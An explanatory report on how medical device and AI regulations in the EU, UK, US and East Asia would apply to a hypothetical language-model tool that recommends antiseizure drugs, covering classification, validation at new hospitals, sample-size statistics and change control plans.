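At least one language model product has passed this process. In 2025 the German company Validated Medical Information obtained a Class IIb certificate for Prof. Valmed, which supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment by answering health professionals' questions from a curated collection of medical documents. Prof. Valmed is a closer precedent for the antiseizure tool than UpDoc, because its language model composes the clinical answer. Other companies can learn little from it about the evidence they need, because the EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only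 for Class III and implantable devices. The FDA publishes a summary even for a routine 510(k) clearance.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 is a separate EU law that covers AI in many sectors. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as quoted in Obelis Group's *AI Medical Devices* (2025). Among the systems it allows, the strictest requirements apply to those it classes as high-risk.

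Under the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one, and that device needs third-party assessment before sale, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. The device class therefore determines whether the system is high-risk, but the AI Act does not change the device class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out. Rule 11 requires a notified body to assess most decision support, so most of it is also high-risk AI. Different rules apply to devices that hospitals build for themselves.

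The MDCG (2025), a group of experts from the member states' device authorities, and the EU's AI Board jointly issued guidance on how medical device law and the AI Act fit together. High-risk devices must comply with both. The AI Act adds requirements for data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale, according to *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary by NSF, a testing and certification organisation. A manufacturer can cover both laws' requirements in one quality system and one technical file, and the notified body can assess them together. The guidance also covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, according to Al-Faruque's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (2025).

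The AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. This addresses moves between hospitals more directly than the FDA's proposed benchmarks do. If the maker intended the antiseizure tool for rural general hospitals, it would have trouble defending data only from university clinics. But the requirement concerns types of setting, so the maker does not have to collect data at hospital C itself.

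*Learning in use.* For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, the Act requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, if the tool recommended carbamazepine during the lamotrigine shortage at hospital A and doctors accepted the advice, the tool would store a preference that came partly from its own recommendations.

Rajesh and colleagues chose stored lessons partly so that a clinic could adapt their epilepsy system without the "retraining, validation, and audit burden" of changing a model's weights. The AI Act does not clearly exempt such a system, because it does not define learning as a change in weights. A memory that keeps growing after release and alters the tool's recommendations would probably count as learning. But clinicians can read stored lessons as text, so a company can document them more easily than a change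 to billions of weights.

*Human oversight.* The maker has to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. In the EU, regulated software must therefore let clinicians question its output, and doing so does not exempt it from regulation. Rajesh and colleagues propose using confidence scores to let high-confidence cases proceed without additional specialist review. In hospital C, this would leave a general physician as the only overseer, and the maker would have to show that general physicians can do that job.

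*Documentation.* The company must describe how it designed and tested the system, and the system must keep automatic logs. Since August 2025, suppliers of foundation models have also had to tell companies that build on their models about each model's capabilities and limits, and the type and origin of its training data. Some openly released models are exempt. These duties partly solve a problem that the antiseizure tool's maker would face in the United States, where it would depend on whatever the supplier chose to disclose.

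Hospitals that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Hospital C controls whether kidney results reach the tool as numbers or as scanned images, so it could share responsibility for that failure with the manufacturer.

### The delayed dates and the unfinished reform

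None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, set a start date of August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The original Act's date was August 2, 2027. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates.

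The amendment includes a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, if hospital A bought the antiseizure tool in early 2028, the company could install the same design at hospitals B and C in 2029 under the old terms. After a significant redesign, all the requirements would apply at once, which may discourage companies from making some useful improvements.

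Three smaller changes also affect clinical tools. Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary. Hospitals must take measures to support AI literacy among staff, although the law sets no particular level. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as their underlying model, but it has no exclusive power over medical devices, so a foundation model developer that sold its own clinical device would still answer to national authorities. The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", according to a European Parliament summary, but this makes little difference to the antiseizure tool, which is a device in its own right.

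Whether medical devices should remain in the high-risk regime is still in dispute. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Products under Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while those under Section B must meet only the particular requirements that the Commission applies to them through a further act. Medical Device Network reports that on March 26, 2026, Parliament voted by a large majority to move devices from Section A to Section B. The Council wanted to keep parallel duties under the AI Act and medical device law, and its position prevailed, as the trade association MedTech Europe acknowledged. The final deal moved only machinery to Section B. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the Commission can limit AI Act requirements where a sector's own law already contains similar ones, including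 for medical devices.

The same question came up again on December 16, 2025, when the Commission proposed a second bill, a revision of the device regulations that would move them to Section B. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, this would take devices out of the default scope of the high-risk requirements and end the automatic double assessment. The bill would also lower the risk class of some software, so certain decision support tools could also avoid review by a notified body.

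Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the bill in December. Parliament's health committee voted on December 3 and largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, criticised "exemptions from the AI Act", which suggests that the move to Section B survived the vote. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text, so as of December 2026 devices remain in Section A and their start date is still August 2028.

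MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the move would not reduce oversight. Its example is software that helps pathologists find cancer. The maker must already prove the software's clinical validity and manage its safety throughout the product's life, and MedTech Europe says a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work without adding a meaningful check. TÜV-Verband disagrees, and had already warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "sector exit" from the AI Act. Both groups have a commercial interest, since device makers pay for assessments and some of TÜV-Verband's members carry them out.

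The industry's argument is convincing on clinical validity, which device law covers thoroughly. It is weaker on representative training data and on systems that learn from their own advice, because the Medical Device Regulation has no specific rules on either. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* notes that the Commission would have to update the device regulations' requirements in light of the AI Act. Little protection would be lost if it did so before devices left Section A, but if devices moved first, the antiseizure tool could spend some years under neither set of AI rules. One specialist interviewed by Medical Device Network supports the change but expected a "disorderly transition".

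### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put the EU's older directives into British law, so the current Rule 11 does not apply there. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark for now. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation.

A language model can be a device under British law if its developer intends it for a medical purpose. In a 2023 blog post, Johan Ordish of the MHRA wrote that general-purpose models without medical claims are unlikely to qualify, while models a developer has adapted for medical purposes probably do. The older classification rules put much of the software that gives advice in Class I, though they were not written for such software. The manufacturer of a Class I device declares conformity itself and registers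 the product with the MHRA. The agency has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes.

The MHRA also uses the AI Airlock, a programme it launched in 2024, to test how to regulate AI. Companies work with the regulator in a controlled setting on products that raise difficult questions, but taking part does not authorise a product for sale. The pilot included two language model tools. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, and a Philips tool drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report.

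The two products raise different problems for a tester. A tester can compare an answer drawn from a guideline with the passage it came from. A scan summary has to agree with the radiologist's detailed findings, and it can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence is true. The antiseizure tool could fail in either way, by misquoting a guideline or by omitting an earlier drug reaction. A second round of the Airlock, which began in 2025, includes software that writes clinical notes.

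In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, a professor who studies the regulation of medical AI, and his deputy is Henrietta Hughes, the patient safety commissioner for England. The commission's call for evidence asked, among other things, how manufacturers, health care organisations and clinicians should share responsibility, a question the FDA has also left open. American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

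### South Korea, China and Japan

South Korea was the first country to issue a guideline specifically for generative AI devices. Its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published the guideline in January 2025, the same month that a new law on digital medical products took effect. It explains which generative products are devices, what a manufacturer should file and how to evaluate performance. A generative product still falls into one of the country's four risk classes, according to its purpose and the harm it could cause, because the guideline does not create a separate legal category. The FDA, by comparison, has so far issued only a discussion paper.

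Under a 2021 guideline from China's National Medical Products Administration, AI software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its core function is to process data produced by medical devices, such as scans, heart tracings and laboratory measurements. Patients' descriptions of their symptoms and the written conclusions of test reports do not count as medical device data. A language model that works only from such text may therefore fall outside device law, even if it gives detailed advice about treatment.

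For software that counts as a medical device, China's guideline assigns Class III, the highest class, if the algorithm is not yet well established in medical use and the software supports decisions, for example by giving guidance on medication. A separate rule on online consultations forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

Japan considers how much a program's output contributes to diagnosis or treatment and the risk if the program malfunctions. Its device law does not cover programs that pose very little risk to life or health. In 2018, the health ministry stated that when a doctor uses AI to support diagnosis or treatment, the doctor makes the final decision and remains responsible for it.

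### Where the antiseizure tool would stand

Suppose the company offers the same version of the tool in every country. The tool reads clinic notes and kidney test results, then gives doctors a short ranked list of drugs with doses and quotes a guideline for each.

| Market | Is it a device? | Likely class or route | Who reviews it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Perhaps not, if it meets all four criteria of the exclusion | If a device, probably De Novo | FDA, if a device |
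| European Union and Northern Ireland | Yes | Probably Class IIb, and high-risk AI from August 2028 under current law | Notified body |
| Great Britain | Yes | Probably Class I | Nobody outside the company |
| South Korea | Probably | Depends on purpose and possible harm | The ministry or a body it designates |
| China | Depends on whether processing device data is its core function | Class III if it is | National regulator, if a device |
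| Japan | Probably | Class II or above | National review agency or a registered certifier |

The tool's explanations matter most in the United States, where they could take it out of device regulation. In China, its use of kidney results matters more. Because the tool calculates doses from these laboratory values, the Chinese regulator could decide that it processes device data and belongs in Class III. A version that read only the doctors' letters would have a good case for staying outside the device rules and would be easier to sell in China, but it would be more dangerous to patients without the kidney results.

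The contrast is sharpest within the United Kingdom, where a hospital in Belfast could buy the tool only after a notified body had examined the clinical evidence, while a hospital in Liverpool could buy it on the company's own declaration.

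## Does use in a new hospital require new validation?

Once a company can lawfully sell a tool, it can ordinarily install the tool in another hospital without sending the regulator new evidence. The product must stay the same, and the hospital must follow its intended use and labelling, which includes the instructions and technical requirements supplied with it. Regulators mostly leave the company and the hospital to check whether the tool works there.

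### What the law requires at each new site

For a device with a 510(k) clearance, the FDA requires a new application when the company significantly changes the device's design, components, manufacturing method or intended use. Under the regulation quoted in the FDA's guidance on modified devices, a change is significant if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. These conditions don't depend on who buys the device. If another university hospital with its own epilepsy specialists buys the antiseizure tool, the company hasn't changed the product or its purpose.

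The European Union's rules are similar. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a company may put a device into service if it complies with the law when properly installed and used for its intended purpose. Member states may not restrict the sale of a compliant device, so a tool certified by a German notified body doesn't need a second review in Portugal before a hospital in Lisbon installs it. The company must tell its notified body about substantial changes to the device and wait for approval of some of them, but installing the device in another hospital doesn't change it.

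The existing authorisation may not be enough if the new hospital differs in ways that the intended use or labelling doesn't cover. The table shows how this applies to an antiseizure tool. Its maker describes it as software for neurologists who treat adults at planned clinic visits, and says it uses notes in English and numerical kidney results.

| What differs at the new hospital | Does the authorisation cover it? | What the company would need |
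|---|---|---|
| Location only | Yes | Correct installation |
| Children instead of adults | No | Evidence in children and a new review |
| General physicians instead of neurologists | No | Evidence that general physicians can use the advice safely, and probably a new review |
| Notes in Spanish | No | Tests on Spanish notes, and probably a new review |
| Kidney results as scanned images | No | A corrected data connection, or a redesigned and retested tool |
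| Emergency department instead of clinic | No | Evidence for urgent decisions and a new review |

The FDA's clearance of the insulin app UpDoc lets the company add support for Spanish and Mandarin only after its planned tests. This suggests that the agency doesn't treat another language as a trivial difference. The difference is easy to overlook because a language model can often read Spanish without modification.

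These limits restrict the company more than the doctor. US law generally lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for a purpose its maker has not claimed, so a neurologist at hospital A could use the adult tool for a 15-year-old. The company may not promote that use. Hospital B treats only children, so selling the tool to B would be strong evidence that the company intends it for children.

A hospital that edits the tool's prompt or documents raises a separate issue, because it may have altered the device.

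### How many hospitals should supply the first evidence?

If regulators don't review each installation, the evidence behind the original authorisation has to represent the hospitals that buy the tool later. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes specific recommendations on this. It covers AI devices in general, so it would apply to any language model tool that is a medical device.

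In the draft, the FDA calls relying on a single site "generally not appropriate" for judging whether data represent the intended patients. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse clinical sites or health care systems in the United States "may be appropriate". It also recommends using different kinds of hospital, such as a large academic centre and a community hospital, and testing on data from sites that did not supply the development data.

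The FDA separates the sites because a model can learn features of a hospital instead of features of a disease. If every patient with a disease was scanned on the same machine, a model might learn to recognise the machine. A test on data with the same flaw would not expose the error. A language model could similarly rely on a note template that only hospital A's epilepsy clinic uses.

The draft also recommends reporting separate results for each clinical site and, where relevant, for each device configuration and level of user skill. This goes further than the benchmarks in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, which don't compare hospitals. However, unless a company makes a specific claim about a site, the FDA doesn't expect it to recruit enough patients there for a statistically reliable result, so a site's results may come from few patients.

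A company that tests its tool abroad has to explain how the foreign patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a larger share of American data than other devices, because they can be more sensitive to peculiarities of the data. Evidence from the Ugandan epilepsy clinics alone would probably not be enough for FDA authorisation.

Testing at three hospitals can easily miss an uncommon problem. Suppose one hospital in ten stores kidney results as scanned images. If a company picks three test hospitals at random, the chance that at least one uses scans is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. The company would need 29 hospitals to raise the chance to 95%. It could do much better by asking hospitals how they store their results and including one that uses scans, even if it tests at only three.

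The guidance is still a draft and does not bind companies. An earlier FDA agenda gave the final version lower priority, but on October 1, 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The same list includes a separate draft on generative AI. As of December 2026, the FDA had finalized neither document, so a company that wants certainty about its choice of sites has to ask the agency in advance.

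Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, due to apply to medical devices from August 2028, requires data that suit the intended setting but sets no number of sites. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data from that setting. Data from three university hospitals in different countries, though geographically diverse, would not qualify a tool intended for rural general hospitals for this presumption.

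A company can make local testing a condition of use by requiring it in the device's instructions. In its draft, the FDA asks companies for instructions on connecting the device to a hospital's data systems and checking that the inputs are compatible. The FDA gives the example of a field labelled "sex", which may mean sex at birth in the company's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's. Companies should also describe any calibration that users must repeat to maintain performance. If the antiseizure tool's instructions required each hospital to check 50 local cases before switching it on, a hospital that skipped the check would be using the tool outside its labelling. In the EU, the AI Act will require hospitals to follow the instructions for high-risk systems, so the hospital itself would also have a legal duty to do the check.

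### What hospitals are advised to do

In the United States, the most prominent advice to hospitals comes from two private bodies. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) includes health systems and technology companies. They published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It covers clinical and administrative tools, whether or not they are medical devices, so it also applies to decision support that Congress has excluded from FDA regulation.

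Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital. Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend finding out whether anyone has tested the tool on the populations the hospital serves, and making sure someone has tuned or tested it on local data. After installation, the hospital should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork.

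The recommendations set no sample size, accuracy threshold or timetable. A hospital may validate the tool itself, hire another company or rely on support from the vendor, as long as the contract specifies who is responsible. CHAI says each organisation can interpret "appropriate local validation" flexibly. A rural hospital can therefore use the advice, but two hospitals could follow it and do very different amounts of testing. One might compare the antiseizure tool's advice with 200 past cases, while the other might accept a vendor's report on a hospital it considers similar.

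The guidance is non-binding and voluntary, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a law firm's summary by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A court could still treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does, particularly if many hospitals adopt it.

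Many hospitals already do some local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those in a larger system were more likely to test.

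The figures come from the hospitals' own reports, predate the Joint Commission's guidance and mostly concern older predictive models. They also don't show how thorough the testing was, since a hospital that looked at 30 alerts and one that followed 30,000 patients could both answer yes. The link with finances is a concern for a hospital like C, which may differ most from the university hospitals that supply much of the development data and also have the least money for testing.

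### The argument for testing at every hospital

Some researchers think that local testing should be the main standard of evidence. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, make the case in five steps:

1. External validation has become the final test before use, because researchers rarely study models after hospitals have adopted them.
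2. Researchers often choose the test data because they are available, even if they don't represent the hospitals that will use the model.
3. Patients, care and data collection differ between hospitals and change over time, so success on a few datasets doesn't guarantee success at the next hospital.
4. A model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its output, and this varies between teams and hospitals.
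5. Testing at the hospital itself, repeated over time, can account for these differences.

They conclude that each hospital should test a model before using it and at intervals afterwards. The hospital would first test it on past records, then run it silently on current patients, compare its output with what happened, and use the results to fine-tune it. Companies outside health care already maintain many machine learning systems this way, monitoring them continuously and retraining when performance falls.

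*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine (15%) tested a model on independent data from another institution, so most models in this field haven't had even the test that Youssef and colleagues consider inadequate. These are mainly research models, and a company seeking authorisation would usually have to show more. Lee and colleagues also favour local adaptation over installing one model widely, partly because hospitals record important predictors inconsistently.

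The third step is convincing for models that use data about how a hospital delivers care, which Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs. They point out that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, we would have to ask how that was possible. The same reasoning applies to sepsis models that depend on clinicians' test orders.

Measurements closer to biology may carry over better between hospitals. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, report growing calls for testing at each site before use. But they also describe a program that measures how the heart muscle shortens with each beat, and its results agreed closely with manual measurements across patient groups that differed in population and imaging methods. The antiseizure tool is more like the readmissions model,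 because it depends on what clinicians write down and which results reach the record.

The fourth step concerns how staff respond to the tool's advice, which neither external validation on stored records nor a silent trial can measure. To test whether the tool is useful, a hospital would have to start using it and study what happens, accepting some risk to patients.

The argument supports adding local tests, but it doesn't show that they should replace external validation. A regulator needs evidence before any hospital buys the tool, so a test at the first buyer comes too late. Without external validation, the first hospitals to install a tool would have little reason to expect it to work, and their patients would bear the risk. External studies can also rule out a tool that fails everywhere, so that each hospital doesn't have to discover the failure itself.

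Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) start from similar premises in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* but reach a different conclusion. They expect performance to vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. They therefore call for more extensive validation studies that measure how much performance varies, followed by monitoring and updating. From a good study of this kind, hospital C could learn whether the tool's accuracy typically differs between hospitals by two points or by twenty. C can reasonably do a brief local check if the difference is two points, but if it is twenty, the average from other hospitals is a poor guide to the tool's accuracy at C.

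### What a small hospital can measure

Local testing costs money and staff time, but a small hospital may face a more basic limit, which is that it sees too few patients. Suppose that a tool warns of a serious complication, and a hospital wants to estimate its sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the hospital observes *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

*d* = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

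Solving for *n* gives the number of true cases the hospital needs:

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>.

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or about 246. If 2% of patients develop the complication, the hospital has to follow about 12,300 patients to observe 246 cases. At 5,000 admissions a year, this takes about two and a half years. The table shows how the answer changes if the hospital accepts a wider margin or if the complication is more common.

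| Patients with the complication | Margin of error | True cases needed | Patients needed | Time at 5,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 2.5 years |
| 2% | 10 points | 62 | 3,100 | 7 months |
| 7% | 5 points | 246 | 3,500 | 8 months |
| 10% | 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 6 months |

Repeating the test each quarter makes the problem worse because each estimate uses fewer cases. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a 2% rate sees about 25 true cases a quarter, so a quarterly sensitivity estimate of 80% would have a margin of about 16 points. That is too wide to distinguish a tool that still works from one that has become considerably less sensitive. The hospital could narrow the margin by combining two and a half years of cases, but the supplier might have replaced the model several times in that period. The estimate would then average several versions,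 some no longer in use.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows which patients had the complication. Past records may already contain enough cases to avoid the wait, but someone has to identify them reliably. Staff can't review only the patients the tool flagged, because measuring sensitivity also requires finding the cases it missed. Billing codes are a cheap way to identify cases but are sometimes wrong, and careful review by clinicians is expensive.

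The antiseizure tool avoids the problem of rare events, because every patient gets a recommendation that an expert can judge. But by the same formula, the hospital still needs 246 judgements to estimate the share of acceptable recommendations to within five percentage points, if the true share is 80%. If a neurologist spends 15 minutes on each, the review takes about 62 hours. Hospital C has no neurologist and would have to pay one from elsewhere, possibly again after each major update.

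A hospital needs far fewer patients to estimate the rate of false alarms, because most patients don't have the complication. If the specificity is 90%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 880 admissions, or roughly two months. Staff would then know whether the number of alerts is tolerable, although they still wouldn't know how many cases the tool misses.

Checking the data connection takes even less work. Suppose kidney results fail to reach the antiseizure tool for one patient in five at hospital C. If staff compare 20 randomly chosen records with what the tool received, the chance that they see no failure is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or just over 1%. A pharmacist could make this comparison in an afternoon. A small hospital may have too few patients to promise a precise estimate of accuracy, but that is a poor reason to do no local testing.

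### Sharing the work between hospitals

Youssef and colleagues argue that even small amounts of local data, collected in a short silent trial, can help adapt a model. But a silent trial, in which the model's output is hidden, needs as many cases for a precise estimate as a trial in ordinary use, so hospital C would take just as long to reach 246 true cases.

Shared testing services could help with cost and expertise. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes laboratories that would test models for many hospitals. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, who both worked on that proposal, also signed the argument for recurring local validation. A laboratory could employ neurologists and statisticians whom hospital C can't afford. However, if it tested the antiseizure tool only on its own data, that would be another external validation. To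 find the missing kidney results, it would need access to C's records or a test that C's staff could run.

Hospitals can also pool their results. Ten hospitals like the one in the table would see 246 true cases in about three months. In some projects, the patient records never leave the hospitals. Bennett and colleagues describe a German study that used federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The researchers retrained a heart measurement program on data from 3,226 participants, and its results were more consistent than those of the original program or expert readers. That study was about retraining, but hospitals could use a similar arrangement to share test results.

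A pooled average can hide a hospital where the tool works badly. A better method combines the average with local results, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose that a tool's sensitivity averages 80% across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of five points between them. In six months, a small hospital observes 50 true cases and the tool catches 35, or 70%. On its own, this result is compatible with anything from about 57% to 83%. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, or 0.0042, while the variance between hospitals is 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0025. The weight on the local result is then

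0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0042) = 0.37.

The combined estimate is 0.37 × 70% + 0.63 × 80%, or about 76%, with a range of about 68% to 84%. This range is narrower than the one from the hospital's 50 cases alone, entirely because of tests done elsewhere. Another reason to keep external validation, then, is that the studies Youssef and colleagues want to replace would make local testing more informative.

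The method assumes that the small hospital belongs to the same general population of hospitals as the others. If hospital C's record system fails to pass on kidney results and nobody has noticed, the average from hospitals with working connections will raise C's estimate and make the tool look safer than it is. Hospital C should therefore check its data connection before it relies on results from other hospitals.

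## When does a change to the tool need a new authorisation?

The company behind the antiseizure tool will want to change it after release, for example by improving the prompt, adding a guideline, letting the memory grow or moving to a newer foundation model. In the United States, the company has to apply to the FDA again for any significant change that the agency has not authorised in advance.

### The default test in the United States

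Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a company needs a new 510(k) clearance for a major change in a device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The same test normally applies to later changes to a De Novo device, so it would probably apply to the antiseizure tool. The test for devices with premarket approval is broader and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

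The company first judges for itself whether a change is significant. If it decides that the change isn't, it records the change in its quality system and releases it. It can't skip the application just because it expects the change to help, since a large improvement also affects effectiveness.

The test applies to the whole device, so a change may need a new authorisation even if the model is frozen. In *MedicalRSI* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, a small model analysed the mistakes of seven other language models and rewrote the instructions and tools around them. The seven models' scores rose by 16.8 to 32.3 points, though their weights stayed the same. Such changes can also do harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, as judged by a language model, but also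 reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on which model received it.

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main device statute. It allows a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, listing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, provided that it follows the plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), by the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes three connected parts of a plan.

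In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms.

In the *description of modifications*, the company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. In the example, it aims for significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity no more than a stated margin below the original device's. It also says how often it expects to release updates.

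In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets pass marks in advance and keeps the test cases separate from development. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. If a company compared each update only with the one before, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to two points each time, six updates could all pass and still lower accuracy by 12 points.

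If a version fails its tests, the company records the failure and doesn't release it. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that this applies only to an "unresolvable failure", so the company may test again if it traces the problem to something outside the plan. Retesting is sensible when the cause is a corrupted data file, but a company could abuse this option by retesting a weak version until it passes.

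In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This matters for the antiseizure tool because its parts interact. One update might restrict the tool to drugs in stock, and another might rule out some of those drugs for older patients. Each update could pass its own test, but together they could leave some patients with no suitable recommendation.

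The company also has to say whether each change is manual, meaning a person helps make or approve it, or automatic, meaning software does everything. The FDA also calls automatic changes continuous learning. It says it will consider plans for such changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests setting limits on them.

A change can also be global, meaning it is the same on every copy of the device, or local, meaning it differs between hospitals or patients. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* points out that a company has to justify local differences. The FDA also wants the labelling to describe the version each user has, including any site-specific modifications.

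If the antiseizure tool's maker tests one new prompt and sends it to every hospital, the change is manual and global. Automatic, local changes, such as a memory that grows unsupervised at hospital A, are the hardest to review because each hospital would have a different product and nobody would have approved the latest version.

### What a plan cannot include

Under section 515C, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. A plan for an adult epilepsy tool therefore can't extend the tool to the children at hospital B. The plan might add a claim about adults over 80, because the FDA accepts some changes for a subgroup of the original population once the company has enough data on that subgroup.

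A plan usually can't cover new claims or new kinds of user either. In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The company would need a new application to advertise this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Another of the FDA's examples, which Ballard Spahr describes, is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for clinicians. Under a plan, the company can extend the software to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but can't add heat imaging or offer the product to patients.

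A plan must describe each change in enough detail for the FDA to judge it beforehand. Revising the plan usually requires a new application. Baumhardt reports that a company can use a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to its own device, to revise an existing plan but not to obtain its first one. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

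The first change plan for a tool that recommends treatments could influence later products. If the FDA authorises a plan through the De Novo route, it expects to write special controls for that type of device, and these controls may include requirements for change plans.

### Prompts, guidelines and learned memory

The FDA's guidance on change plans draws mainly on devices that companies retrain, and none of its six worked examples is a language model. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper is more relevant to the antiseizure tool. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA recognises in that paper that generative devices can change through their prompts, retrieval strategies and safeguards as well as their models. The agency is considering responses that range from a note in the company's quality records to authorisation before release. It hasn't said which changes would need which response,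 so we have to infer how the default test applies to the antiseizure tool.

| Change | What the FDA's texts say | What probably follows for the antiseizure tool |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Prompts are a source of change, but no text says when an edit is significant | A correction that leaves the advice the same needs only a record. A line that changes the choice of drug or removes a warning could need a new application |
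| New local guideline | Retrieval strategies are a source of change, but no text says whether each new document counts | Ordinary use if the FDA authorised a store for local guidelines. Otherwise, a possible significant change if treatment could differ |
| Growing memory | Plans can cover automatic changes to a model, but no text deals with stored lessons | A modification, and a significant one if the lessons could substantially change treatment |
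| New model from the supplier | Supplier updates are a source of change, and the FDA asks how companies should detect them | Probably significant, because any recommendation could change |

It is hard to tell whether changing the guidelines in a tool's document store is a modification or ordinary use. The tool receives new patient records every day, and nobody calls that a change to the device. Hospitals are meant to update the document store too, but its contents affect every patient with the same condition. The most workable boundary is what the company described and tested in its application. For example, the company could specify that the store accepts current epilepsy guidelines from named medical societies, and show that the tool still works when guidelines disagree. A hospital that added one of those guidelines would then be using the device as authorised. If the application described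 a fixed collection, replacing a document would change the design.

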